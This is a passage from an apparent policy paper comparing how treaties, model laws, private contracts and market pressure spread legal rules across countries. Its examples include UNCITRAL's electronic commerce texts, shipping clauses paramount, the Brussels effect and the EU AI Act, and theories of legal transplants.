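Of the barriers Hoekstra describes, low visibility applies least here. Politicians can win attention with AI, and the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a government that wants to act on AI can pass its own law, and take credit for it, without the treaty. Short windows for ratification matter more. The United States signed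 four months before a change of president, and the new administration has not sought ratification.

The convention also offers no material reward for ratifying, such as cheaper credit for a state's companies, easier access to the EU market or recognition of its safety tests. Governments could add a reward later, as export credit agencies did for aircraft. They could, for example, offer faster export licences for advanced AI chips to countries that have joined and implemented a safety treaty. The aircraft discount was easy to defend because lenders faced less risk in countries that enforced the treaty. An exporting government could defend faster chip licences in the same way only if the AI treaty's duties made misuse or theft less likely, and the present convention has few such duties.

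## Model laws and principles that states may copy in part

A state can enact a model law without waiting for a minimum number of other states to join, and its legislature can leave out the articles it dislikes. In the adoption formula, this freedom raises the state's own gain and reduces the burden of changing its law. But it reduces the gain from each partner, since the partners' versions may differ.

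Drafting a model law instead of a convention saves only some of the work. The American law professor Henry Gabriel argued in *The Use of Soft Law in the Creation of Legal Norms* that drafters of both face much the same pressures, because a model law must still suit national legal traditions and get through a legislature.

### The 1996 model on electronic commerce

When UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996, many statutes required documents to be written, signed or original, and it was often unclear whether an email met these requirements. The drafters addressed this without rewriting each statute. They used a method called functional equivalence, under which an electronic record satisfies a paper requirement if it serves the same purpose. Writing lets people consult the terms later, so an email counts as writing if it remains accessible. A signature identifies the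 signer and shows approval, so any method that does both reliably enough counts as a signature. The Model Law also bars courts from rejecting a record merely because it is electronic, and it favours no particular technology.

UNCITRAL lists legislation "based on or influenced by" its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The United States accounts for 53 of the 171 jurisdictions and Canada for 13. The United Kingdom is one of the 88 states, but only because of laws in Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and six overseas territories. Germany and Japan are not on the list. Twenty-two of the 88 states left out the provisions on electronic signatures.

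The count can also rise without any new legislation. Gabriel found 65 states on the list in March 2019, and there are now 88. Only 17 of the 88 have a listed national law from 2019 or later, so several of the states added since then must have had older laws that UNCITRAL learned of afterwards. The list probably still omits some laws. In a survey by UNCITRAL (2025), the 23 governments that replied generally thought they had implemented more of its texts than its website showed.

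Some legislatures have treated a convention as a model law. In 2005 UNCITRAL updated several of the 1996 rules in a convention on electronic communications in international contracts. The convention is in force in only a few states, but more than thirty have copied provisions from it into their own law, including some that never joined it.

### Control in place of possession

A bill of lading is harder to replace with a digital file than an ordinary contract is, because the right to the goods goes with the paper, and only one person can hold the paper at a time. If the bill were a digital file, its owner could sell identical copies to two buyers.

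UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, adopted in 2017, covers bills of lading, promissory notes and similar documents. It replaces possession of a paper document with control of an electronic record. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the system that holds the record must reliably identify one version as authoritative, show who controls it and transfer that control.

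Suppose an exporter in Santos sells a cargo of coffee to a buyer in Hamburg while the coffee is at sea. The exporter transfers control of the electronic bill of lading to the buyer's bank, and the bank transfers it to the buyer after payment. The exporter may still have a copy of the file, but it gives no more right to the coffee than a photocopy of a paper bill would. At the port, the carrier delivers only to the person in control of the bill.

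The model law does not prescribe how to build such a system, so a firm could use a central registry or a blockchain. If the parties go to court, a judge decides whether the method was reliable enough, so a bank lending against a cargo cannot be certain in advance that a court will accept the electronic bill.

In June 2026 UNCITRAL listed 13 states with legislation based on or influenced by this model. It described the British, Chinese and Marshall Islands laws only as "influenced by" the model. China's law covers only bills of lading, and Mauritius's covers only bills of exchange. The United Arab Emirates is listed because of a single financial zone in Abu Dhabi. On 30 November 2026 Australia's government introduced a bill to recognise electronic transferable records, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal government introduces bill to recognise electronic transferable records* (2026).

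The International Chamber of Commerce's Digital Standards Initiative, which supports the model law, tracks countries' progress towards adopting it in eight stages in its *MLETR Tracker*. A government can reach the second stage with a public statement, while the eighth requires a law in force. A country can also have rules on electronic bills without using the model. In UNCITRAL's survey, ten states reported special rules on electronic transferable records, but only two reported applying functional equivalence to them.

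### Why the 2017 model spreads more slowly

The electronic commerce model has been enacted in 88 states and the transferable records model in 13, and much of that gap is due to age. At the end of 2005, when the electronic commerce model was about nine years old, at least 30 of the states now on its list had enacted it. The transferable records model had 13 at a similar age, so it has spread less than half as fast.

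Another explanation is that electronic bills depend on other digital laws. GTR's *Governments 'must look beyond MLETR' in digital trade drive* reported on a paper by the lawyer Theodora Christou, who found that the model law assumes a country's rules on signatures, identity and evidence are already "digital-ready", and that in most countries they are not. A bill might be transferable under one statute while another still requires the underlying contract to be on paper. Germany recognised electronic transport documents in 2013 but has not issued the regulations needed to implement the change.

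UNCITRAL's two lists partly support this explanation. Twelve of the 13 states with a transferable records law, all but the United Kingdom, also have a national law based on the 1996 model. Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Timor-Leste and the Marshall Islands each enacted both laws in a single year. A general law on electronic commerce therefore seems close to a precondition. But the lists include 75 states with the general law and no transferable records law, so either those states lack other parts of the groundwork or something else is holding them back.

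The need for banks, carriers and traders to adopt electronic bills together seems a better explanation. Under the 1996 model, a landlord and tenant in the same town can sign a lease by email as soon as the law takes effect, whatever other countries do. But the exporter in Santos can use an electronic bill only if the carrier, the banks and the buyer all accept it. A state therefore gains a lot from the 1996 model on its own, while most of the gain from the 2017 model depends on its trading partners.

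UNCITRAL's *Preparatory work on enabling end-to-end trade digitalization and paperless trade* (2026) reports that electronic bills have long been valid in Singapore but that firms hardly use them. The private platforms that handle them require every party to a deal to accept the same platform's contract. The model law could reduce dependence on these platforms by giving the record legal effect outside them. South Korea runs a central registry that restricts foreign electronic bills. In the United Kingdom, which passed its law in 2023, pilot projects cut costs, but many small firms do not know about the law, and traders are unsure whether other countries will recognise their records.

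Low use then weakens the case for legislation elsewhere. Canada has not adopted any UNCITRAL model law on electronic commerce since the 1996 one. Slaw suggested that Canadian businesses, and then governments, may see the need for legislation once electronic bills become more common. But electronic bills are unlikely to become common while many countries do not recognise them.

UNCITRAL has also made adoption harder by producing six overlapping texts on electronic commerce, some of which define the same concept differently. Its secretariat concedes that this can put states off. In September 2025 the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, tried to solve the problem with a single model law that combines the newer UNCITRAL texts and lets each country adapt the parts. But governments now have one more text to consider. According to China Daily's *China, 25 other countries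 sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026), 26 states signed the Accra Convention in October 2026, and South Korea is considering both that convention and the 2017 model law.

Trade agreements have also promoted the 1996 model more strongly than the 2017 model. UNCITRAL cites a dataset of 465 agreements with provisions on digital trade. Of these, 42 refer to keeping national law consistent with the 1996 model, and the commitment is binding in 28. Only 13 have a provision on electronic transferable records, and it is binding in two. States can therefore use a trade agreement to make a voluntary text binding, but few have done so for the 2017 model.

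### The 2024 model on automated contracts

UNCITRAL's newest text on electronic commerce, the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, covers contracts that software, such as an AI agent, may make or perform without a person reviewing each step. Paper contracts have no equivalent, so the drafters dropped functional equivalence. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on who is responsible for what a system does; otherwise, the party using the system is responsible.

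The model also covers unexpected orders. When a buyer's software orders 10,000 pumps instead of 100, the seller cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known it was a mistake. This protects the buyer from an obvious error, but not from a bad price that looks deliberate.

In UNCITRAL's 2025 survey, six states reported having rules on automation in contracts, seven had them in part and eight had none. The question covered rules of any origin, so the answers do not show how many states had enacted UNCITRAL's model law. The Commonwealth's model law may bring such rules into more national statutes, because it also covers automated contracting, as the Cambridge International Law Journal noted.

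### Two American acts from the same summer

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a US body of about 300 lawyers, judges and law professors appointed under state law, drafts acts for state legislatures to pass. In the summer of 1999 it issued two acts on technology, which allow something close to a controlled comparison of why one text spreads and another does not.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives electronic records and signatures the same legal effect as paper ones. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000), written by a member of the drafting committee, compares the act with the UNCITRAL model. According to UNCITRAL's dates, 38 states had passed it by the end of 2001. Illinois became the 49th in June 2021, leaving New York as the only state without it, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United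 States near full adoption* (2021).

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set rules for software contracts. Maryland and Virginia adopted it by April 2000, and no other state followed. WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* reported in 2002 that three states had acted to block its application. The encyclopedia entry *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* records that the drafters amended it 38 times in response to critics, but only two states had adopted it by 2003.

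The same body drafted both acts at nearly the same time for the same legislatures, but UCITA had organised opponents. Few people lose anything when electronic signatures are accepted, whereas UCITA concerned a dispute between software companies and their customers. In the 1990s buyers often found the licence terms inside the box, after paying. UCITA made such terms enforceable if the buyer had a chance to read them and then used the product, and it gave buyers a right to return the product for a refund. Software companies wanted certainty that their terms would hold, while consumer groups, librarians, film studios and newspaper publishers criticised the draft for different reasons.

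UCITA began as an addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of sales and finance law that state legislatures usually update almost routinely. It also lost its most valuable sponsor in April 1999, when the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics that shares responsibility for the code, withdrew from the project. In *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999) correctly doubted that many states would pass UCITA without that backing.

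They also argued that wide adoption might not matter, because a software company could choose a favourable state's law to govern its licences. One state's statute could then become the standard for the whole industry. This probably explains the blocking laws, since residents of a state that merely declined to pass UCITA could still be bound by contracts governed by Virginia law.

The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the opposition, because Congress gave states a reason to pass the Electronic Transactions Act. A federal law of June 2000 on electronic signatures let a state replace the main federal rules by passing that act. States had no such incentive to pass UCITA.

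### Do states adopt uniform acts where uniformity pays?

Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, asked whether legislatures choose sensibly among the Conference's proposals. They surveyed the proposals and the states' record of adopting them, and used a cost-benefit analysis to identify where uniformity was worthwhile. Uniformity is most useful when several states' laws might apply and the people affected cannot easily settle the matter by contract, as with accidents or small, quick sales. It is least useful in large or long-term contracts, where the parties can name a governing law.

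They found that states tended to adopt acts in areas where uniformity was worthwhile and to reject them elsewhere. This fits the adoption formula and Kozuka's view that partners matter less when firms can handle legal differences in their contracts. But the finding depends on how they classified each act.

UCITA does not fit the theory well. Few people would negotiate the governing law when buying a cheap program, so a common rule should have been valuable. Kobayashi and Ribstein acknowledged in 1999 that their data appeared to predict adoption. Despite the expected gain from uniformity, political opposition kept most states from adopting UCITA.

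The 1996 study also argued that the Conference issued many acts on subjects where uniformity was not worthwhile, and that its influence led states to pass some of them anyway. *The non-uniformity of uniform laws*, Kobayashi's later review of that work, noted that states with small legislative resources adopted more of the proposals, perhaps because they relied on the Conference for drafting. Fewer states adopted the acts that the Conference labelled "model" than those it labelled "uniform" and pressed every state to pass. This suggests that promotion matters as well as content, although the Conference may have saved the "uniform" label for subjects where agreement was more likely.

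Kobayashi concluded that the Conference's process might even undermine uniformity. Few states enacted its 1990s act on limited liability companies, a popular form of small business. In the period Kobayashi and Ribstein studied, a competing model from the American Bar Association produced more uniformity. States can also converge without a central draft by copying one another, much as several have passed similar laws on frontier AI.

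### The UNIDROIT Principles

Contested rules meet less resistance when they are not binding. Gabriel observed that some software contract rules caused bitter disputes during the revision of the Uniform Commercial Code but were hardly noticed when the American Law Institute put them into a non-binding text in 2010. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts have the same advantage. The experts who wrote them sat in a personal capacity, so they could choose the rule they thought best without having to get it through a parliament at home.

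Pate (2010), in *The Future of Harmonization*, defended non-binding texts against the objection that powerful countries and industries write them. Pate replied that conventions also favour the powerful, because keeping a delegation at years of negotiations is expensive. That is true, but a poor country at UNCITRAL at least has a formal right to object to a draft, while a country with no expert in a private working group has no such right, although it can ignore the result.

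Two firms can choose the Principles as a neutral alternative when neither wants the other's law, and arbitrators will generally respect that choice. Most national courts will not accept the Principles as the governing law, but they can apply them as contract terms where they do not conflict with mandatory national rules. In 1996 an appeal court in Grenoble used the Principles to settle a question that the UN sales convention leaves open.

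Judged by citations, the Principles have had little success. Gabriel cited a 2016 compilation that found only 259 court cases and 193 arbitral awards referring to them. Actual use was probably higher, because the compilation counted only reported decisions and arbitration is usually private. Gabriel gave several reasons for the low figure. Many lawyers have not heard of the Principles, others have no need to master a non-binding text, and firms cannot predict how a court or tribunal will read them. Low use and unpredictability reinforce each other, because rules that few people use produce few decisions to clarify them.

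Gabriel thought citations were the wrong test of the Principles' influence. Although UNIDROIT did not design them as a model law, legislatures have used them as one, especially in formerly socialist countries that needed new contract codes. This influence is harder to measure because a code may borrow a rule without acknowledgement, and its drafters might have chosen a similar rule anyway.

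## How companies carry a rule beyond the states that made it

Firms rarely choose the UNIDROIT Principles, but private contracts and products have spread other rules to countries whose legislatures had done nothing about them. Carriers wrote the Hague Rules into bills of lading for voyages that no statute covered. A manufacturer may also sell the same EU-compliant product in every country, because a second version would cost more.

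### The clause paramount

A clause paramount is a term in a bill of lading that subjects the contract to the Hague Rules or a later version of them. It normally prevails over any conflicting term.

Contract alone did not spread the rules at first. *The Hague Rules at 100* (Sturley, 2024) recounts that the International Law Association offered a set of cargo rules in 1885 for firms to write into their bills of lading. Firms already did this with the York-Antwerp Rules, on sharing the cost of saving a ship in danger. The 1885 rules proved unworkable, and the association withdrew them two years later. The voluntary Hague Rules of 1921 relied on the same method. Carriers drafted the bills and could leave the rules out, so cargo owners insisted on legislation.

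Statutes then made the clause routine. Tanzania's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act* of 1927, published on TanzLII, requires every bill of lading issued there under the rules to state that they apply. The US statute of 1936 has a similar requirement. A carrier that used one printed form on all its routes probably found it simplest to include the clause on every voyage, whether or not local law required it.

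The common wording applies the Hague Rules as enacted in the country of shipment. If that country has no such law, the wording applies the law of the country of destination. If neither country's law applies, the 1924 convention governs as contract terms. In a 1997 English case about the ship *Bukhta Russkaya*, the judge applied the 1924 rules in this way to a voyage from Mauritania to Japan, on the basis that neither country had enacted them.

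That case concerned a charterparty, a contract to hire a ship, which the rules do not cover by themselves. Firms often write the rules into charterparties too, and one version or the other governs almost all international sea cargo, according to the UK Supreme Court judgment in *Fimbank Plc v KCH Shipping Co Ltd* (Hamblen, 2024). The terms then have full legal force. In *Fimbank*, a bank claimed that a carrier had handed over 85,510 tonnes of Indonesian coal in India to people with no right to it. The charterparty had extended the amended rules to the bills of lading, so the rules' one-year limit on claims applied. The bank lost because it had waited about two years.

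Contracts can even bring in a version of the rules that a country has declined to adopt. The United States never joined the amended rules, but *Cargo Damages in International Shipments* (1996) describes a line of cases, mostly from a federal court in New York, that applied their higher caps because a clause in the bill of lading named those rules alongside the American statute. Where the rules apply by statute, a contract can raise the cap but not lower it.

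### Old forms and new rules

The clause's weakness is that it can still name the old version of a convention after it has been amended. The bills in the *Superior Pescadores* case dated from 2008 but named the 1924 convention, so the cargo owners asked for about $200,000 on top of the roughly $400,000 the carrier had paid under the amended cap.

In *Yemgas v Superior Pescadores* (Males, 2014), counsel told the trial judge that the old cap, set in gold value, was higher than the cap in the amended rules for packages of up to about 10 tonnes. The amended rules applied by statute because the cargo left from Belgium. The cargo owners argued that the clause was an agreement to raise the cap, and they claimed the higher figure for each package.

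Males thought earlier cases obliged him to read the clause as meaning the 1924 text. He still rejected the claim, because a general reference to the old rules was not an agreement to a higher cap. The Court of Appeal reached the same sum in 2016 by reading the clause as meaning the amended rules. In its judgment, much of which appears in Legal Guide's *Hague-Visby Rules*, the court questioned whether a clause in a 2008 contract could mean the 1924 rules when most maritime nations no longer used them. Nobody had given evidence of how Belgium enacted the amended rules, so the courts assumed it had done so in the same way as England.

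IISTL's *Hague-Visby, gold sovereigns and the reasonable businessman* (2016), a commentary from a shipping law institute, welcomed the ruling but pointed out an exception for forms that mention the 1924 rules and then deal separately with trades where the amended rules are compulsory. In these forms, "Hague Rules" presumably still means the old text when the amended rules are not compulsory. Newer forms avoid the problem by naming the amended rules, as does *Paramount Clause*, a model clause from the shipowners' insurer Skuld. But no one can recall the old forms, and a carrier may keep using them for decades.

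### Three damaged pontoons

Much more money was at stake in the *Dijksgracht* case. In 2019 a French broker and a Dutch carrier arranged by email to ship 23 pontoons from Cork to Geelong, Australia. Three arrived damaged. Ireland had never ratified the amended rules but had copied them into a statute. Australia had its own modified version, and the parties disagreed about whether English or Dutch law governed the contract.

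The trial judge held in 2022 that the contract was a booking note governed by Dutch law, under which the amended rules were compulsory only if the country of loading had ratified them. The note applied only the first eight articles of the Hague Rules, so it excluded the article on gold value. The carrier could therefore limit its liability to £100 in ordinary money for each pontoon. Mondaq's *Ship operators successfully limit their liability to £100 per package* reports that this limited a claim of about €1.2 million to £300.

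On appeal, the Federal Court of Australia reversed this in *Poralu Marine Australia Pty Ltd v MV Dijksgracht* (2023). It found that the parties had already made their contract in an email sent the day before the booking note. In the email they chose English law and adopted the carrier's standard bill of lading, whose clause paramount applied the Hague Rules "as enacted in the country of shipment". Following the *Superior Pescadores*, the court took this to mean the amended rules, as enacted in the Irish statute. Each pontoon weighed at least 80 tonnes, so at 2 SDR per kilogram the cap for the three became at least 480,000 SDR, or about $670,000 at $1.40 to the SDR.

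The outcome of the appeal depended on details of the paperwork, so different paperwork can lead to a different result. In July 2026, Derrington (2026) declined to extend the reasoning to a different booking note in *Smithbridge Guam Inc v Swire Shipping Pte Ltd*, an Australian case about a crane dropped during loading in Brisbane. That dispute went to arbitration in London.

AI developers could also spread a safety code by contract, for example by promising business customers that they will follow it. If they promised to follow the code "as amended" rather than the 2025 text, the promise would also cover later versions. Customers could sue a developer that broke its promise, but other people harmed by the model usually could not sue under the contract.

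### Bradford's five conditions

A product can carry a rule abroad without any clause. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect in a 2020 book of that name. It is de facto when firms apply EU rules worldwide by choice, and de jure when other states enact similar rules. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists Bradford's five conditions for it:

1. The EU market is large enough that firms want to sell there.
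2. The EU has the capacity to write and enforce its rules.
3. The rules are strict, so that a firm that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules as well.
4. The target is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not drive it away. Consumers in Europe stay there, whereas capital can move to another jurisdiction.
5. The firm cannot cheaply split the product or its production by market.

The last condition decides whether a firm applies the rule outside Europe. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of €300 million in the EU before paying €40 million to meet an EU rule there. It will stay in the EU market. If a separate version for the rest of the world would cost €60 million, but applying the rule everywhere would cost only €20 million in lost sales, the developer will apply the rule everywhere. If the separate version would cost €5 million, it will make one and apply the rule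 only in the EU.

The de jure effect can follow from the de facto one. A firm that already bears the cost of a strict rule has a reason to want its competitors bound by it too. According to Sturley, British shipowners reasoned this way in 1921. Once their government had committed itself to legislating, they preferred an international rule that would also bind foreign carriers.

### The conditions applied to the AI Act

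The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit decisions or border control.

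The EU market is large enough to matter to any developer that sells worldwide. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) reports that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe. But market access gives the EU little leverage over a developer that sells nothing there, or over a model that a company keeps for its own use. The EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

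The EU's capacity to regulate is uneven. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* (2026) lists the failures that delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Two standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance. Many member states named their enforcement authorities late, and the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had already proposed a delay of up to 16 months in November 2025, and the duties will now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

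The general-purpose duties stayed on schedule. They began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission is the only enforcer for these models, enforcement doesn't have to wait for 27 governments to appoint their own. EU data protection law has already led to large fines, and Meta alone had paid or faced more than €2.5 billion by Mei and Broyde's count. But the Commission's record on AI models is only months old.

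Strictness is the condition that the AI Act fits least well. The Act covers more models than California's law because its computing threshold is lower, but the two laws impose different kinds of duties. California's law also protects staff who raise safety concerns, as Diplo notes, and requires developers to send their incident reports to the state. A developer that has satisfied the Commission must still meet these requirements in California. Almada adds that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may go further than the Act does.

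The target condition holds fairly well. The Act applies to companies that serve the EU wherever they are based, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters or training its models elsewhere. It can still avoid them by keeping a product out of the EU.

How easily a developer can limit compliance to Europe depends on the duty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so testing the model for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft serves customers everywhere. Developers can vary interfaces, default settings and release dates much more easily. The duties for high-risk systems are also easier to limit to Europe, because a firm can prepare the required documents for a hiring tool it sells to a German bank and skip them for an American one. Postponing those duties therefore delays the part of the Act that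 was less likely to change products abroad.

### What developers have done

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Developers that do not sign still have to comply with the Act by other means. Most of the large American laboratories thus preferred the EU's way of showing compliance to designing their own.

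It is harder to show that the EU caused AI companies' safety practices elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, before the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. These frameworks apply to a model wherever the company sells it. The companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation, since the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021. But the EU's code of practice mostly covers things they were already doing, so its main effect on them may be to make those practices harder to drop.

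Firms have also treated Europe differently when they could. When Google made changes to comply with the EU's competition rules for large platforms, it introduced them for EU users. In June 2024 Apple cited the same rules when it said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users, and it released them on European iPhones only in spring 2025. Meta's September 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models did not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that process images. Apple and Meta made these decisions before the duties on general-purpose AI models began, so they are evidence that firms can split AI products, but weaker evidence of how firms will respond to those duties.

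Almada expects the Act to be influential, but less so than the EU's data protection law. Some countries lack the expertise to apply the Act's rules, and others want to develop their own rules. The firms that might have promoted the Act abroad may lobby against it if they find it too burdensome. Almada also cites work by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung suggesting that Bradford's conditions hold in at least some AI markets. The two views are compatible if the effect is strong for duties attached to the model and weak for other duties.

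### Compliance and consent

Mei and Broyde object to treating this influence as a sign that other societies accept the EU's values. They call it "compliance without consent". Meta and Google changed their systems because fines and exclusion from the market would have cost more than complying, and neither company can consent on behalf of its users. Drawing on Max Weber, they argue that authority is legitimate only if the people subject to it recognise the rule-maker's right to govern them, and users in Kenya had no vote on EU law. Mei and Broyde also see a similarity to the colonial period, when European jurists made European norms a condition of recognition as a full member of international society.

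They are partly criticising a claim about legitimacy that they attribute to Bradford. The market mechanism in Almada's list does not depend on that claim, since a firm can copy a rule it dislikes. But the objection matters to anyone who counts worldwide compliance as agreement. If companies follow EU rules only because of the market, they may stop when the EU weakens its enforcement or another market becomes more valuable.

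The objection is less convincing for Brazil, which Mei and Broyde use as an example. Its Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that shares much of the EU Act's vocabulary. They ask how much of the bill is really Brazilian, noting that it does not mention national sovereignty over data infrastructure. Pressure to keep access to the European market may have influenced the senators, but an elected chamber debated the text and could have rejected it. That gave Brazilians more say than users have when a company changes its product worldwide.

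Without the EU rule, the company's own policy would usually apply to those users, and they have no vote on that either. Their lack of consent also matters more when a rule imposes a contested judgment on them, such as what a chatbot may say about politics. It matters less for a test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the test protects them too and restricts very little that they would want to do.

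## What happens when legislatures copy foreign law

Companies can spread a rule abroad without any action by foreign parliaments, but parliaments also copy foreign rules. A rule or institution that one legal system takes from another is called a legal transplant. It needs no negotiation, and the country that wrote the rule may not know it was copied. The copying country can leave out what it dislikes and change its version later.

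### Watson and Kahn-Freund on which rules travel

In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, the legal historian Alan Watson (1993) denied that a law is closely connected to the society it governs. His evidence came from centuries of borrowing. For example, rules on property between spouses passed from the Visigoths to the whole Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western American states. He argued that lawyers borrow because they need authority for what they propose and would rather cite a respected foreign rule than invent one. He thought it would be fairly easy to draft a single basic code of private law for the entire Western world.

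Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had emigrated from Germany to Britain, was more cautious. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed legal rules on a scale between two kinds of transfer. At one end is a kidney transplant, which the new body may reject. At the other is a carburettor moved between cars, which only has to be fitted properly. He put the adjustment of a shipowner's liability to international standards near the carburettor end.

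Kahn-Freund warned that even technical subjects can meet resistance. Britain accepted the international rules on bills of lading but refused the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques. British lawyers were proud of their own 1882 statute, which much of the common law world had copied, and the Geneva texts protected an innocent buyer of a forged bill in a way that conflicted with an old English principle. He attributed the refusal to the ideology and power of the legal profession.

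Kahn-Freund thought rules bound up with a country's politics were among the hardest to transplant. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt's *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants* summarises his argument that geography, economic conditions and even religion had become weaker barriers to borrowing, while political and ideological differences had become stronger ones. He thought a reformer should therefore ask how power is distributed in both countries, including the power of organised groups such as unions. He had in mind Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which was based partly on American collective bargaining rules. Most unions refused to register under it, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

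Watson and Kahn-Freund disagree less than they seem to, because Watson drew mostly on private law and Kahn-Freund worried mostly about labour and public law. But Kahn-Freund's scale is more useful for judging how well a rule would work once a country has it than whether the country will want it. The Hamburg Rules on sea cargo would have been easy to insert into almost any legal system, but shipowning countries refused them because of the cost.

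### Legrand's objection and Watson's reply

Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer in Paris, rejected the whole idea of legal transplants in a 1997 article, translated into Portuguese as *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*. He argues that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning that a legal community gives them. Judges and lawyers learn how to interpret the words from their education, language and traditions, which are not copied with the text. A country that copies the words therefore gives them its own meaning and ends up with a different rule.

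Legrand's example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, which the House of Lords decided in 1982. The judges held that someone with a public law complaint against a public body must use a special procedure, judicial review, instead of an ordinary lawsuit. French law had long separated public from private cases in this way, but France also had judges with expertise in administration, who ran their own inquiries into the facts. English judges lacked that expertise and did not run such inquiries. English lawyers then spent years arguing about which cases counted as public.

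Watson replied that he had always accepted that a transplanted rule is different in its new home. He argued that countries borrow rules, concepts, institutions and structures, and had never said that they borrow the spirit of a legal system. Legrand had used Walter Benjamin's example that *Brot* means something different to a German than *pain* does to a French person. Watson answered that *pain* also means different things to a poor village housewife and a rich Parisian businessman. A ban on cocaine likewise means different things to a small dealer, a recreational user and the police in the same town. If such differences in meaning were enough to make rules different, a single country could hardly be said to have one law.

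Watson suspected that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses, and he seems to have been right. For Watson, a transplant occurs when one society copies another's law, so Turkey's adoption of the Swiss code in 1926 is a clear case. For Legrand, it would be a transplant only if the Swiss meaning had come too, which he thinks cannot happen. Watson also accepted that the law would still vary from place to place under a common European civil code, but he said that the code would provide a framework for more uniformity and that working with the same text may bring lawyers' thinking closer together.

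Legrand's claim is hard to test, because he treats any difference in legal culture as a difference in the rule. A more useful question is how much of a rule's effect remains when another country adopts it, which depends on the rule. A liability cap of 2 SDR per kilogram produces nearly the same sum in any court that applies it, whereas a duty to act in good faith leaves almost everything to the judge.

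### Good faith in Britain

Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist then at the London School of Economics, chose good faith as his test case. A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts treated a term as unfair if it heavily favoured the business over the consumer, contrary to good faith. Britain copied this wording into its own regulations in 1994. Two years earlier, in *Walford v Miles*, the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

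In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) rejected the metaphor of transplantation because it suggests only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection. He preferred to call an imported rule an irritant, because it sets off changes in the surrounding law and economy that in turn alter the rule. He accepted Watson's evidence that rules move easily within the legal profession, and he asked Legrand to explain the many quick, smooth transfers between Western countries. But he thought both had treated law as either wholly independent of society or wholly part of it. In his view, some rules have only loose ties to the world outside the courts, while others are tightly bound to a particular part of society, such as politics, technology or business.

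German courts had used the good faith clause of the civil code to create duties to disclose information, cooperate and renegotiate when circumstances changed. Teubner linked these duties to an economy in which firms relied on long-term bank finance and lasting relations with suppliers and employees. Such relations require trust, and the duties reduced the risk that one side would abuse it. British firms worked with short-term finance, stronger competition and more direct control by managers. Teubner expected German-style duties of cooperation to meet with "cool indifference" in Britain.

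He predicted that British judges would instead use good faith to restrain powerful firms, and that they would develop it one type of relationship at a time, without a general theory. The attempt to unify contract law would then have produced a new difference between Britain and Germany.

Later cases partly support Teubner's prediction. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), an English judge read a duty of good faith into a distribution contract. Courts have since found similar duties in some long-term contracts, but they still refuse to recognise a general one. This is the piecemeal growth Teubner expected, but the duties have mostly concerned honesty and cooperation between business partners, which is closer to German law than he predicted. It is also hard to know how much the consumer directive contributed, because English judges were reading decisions from other common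 law countries that had already accepted good faith.

### Why legislatures copy

Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, singled out three causes of copying: imposition by force, the prestige of the foreign model, and the hope of better economic performance.

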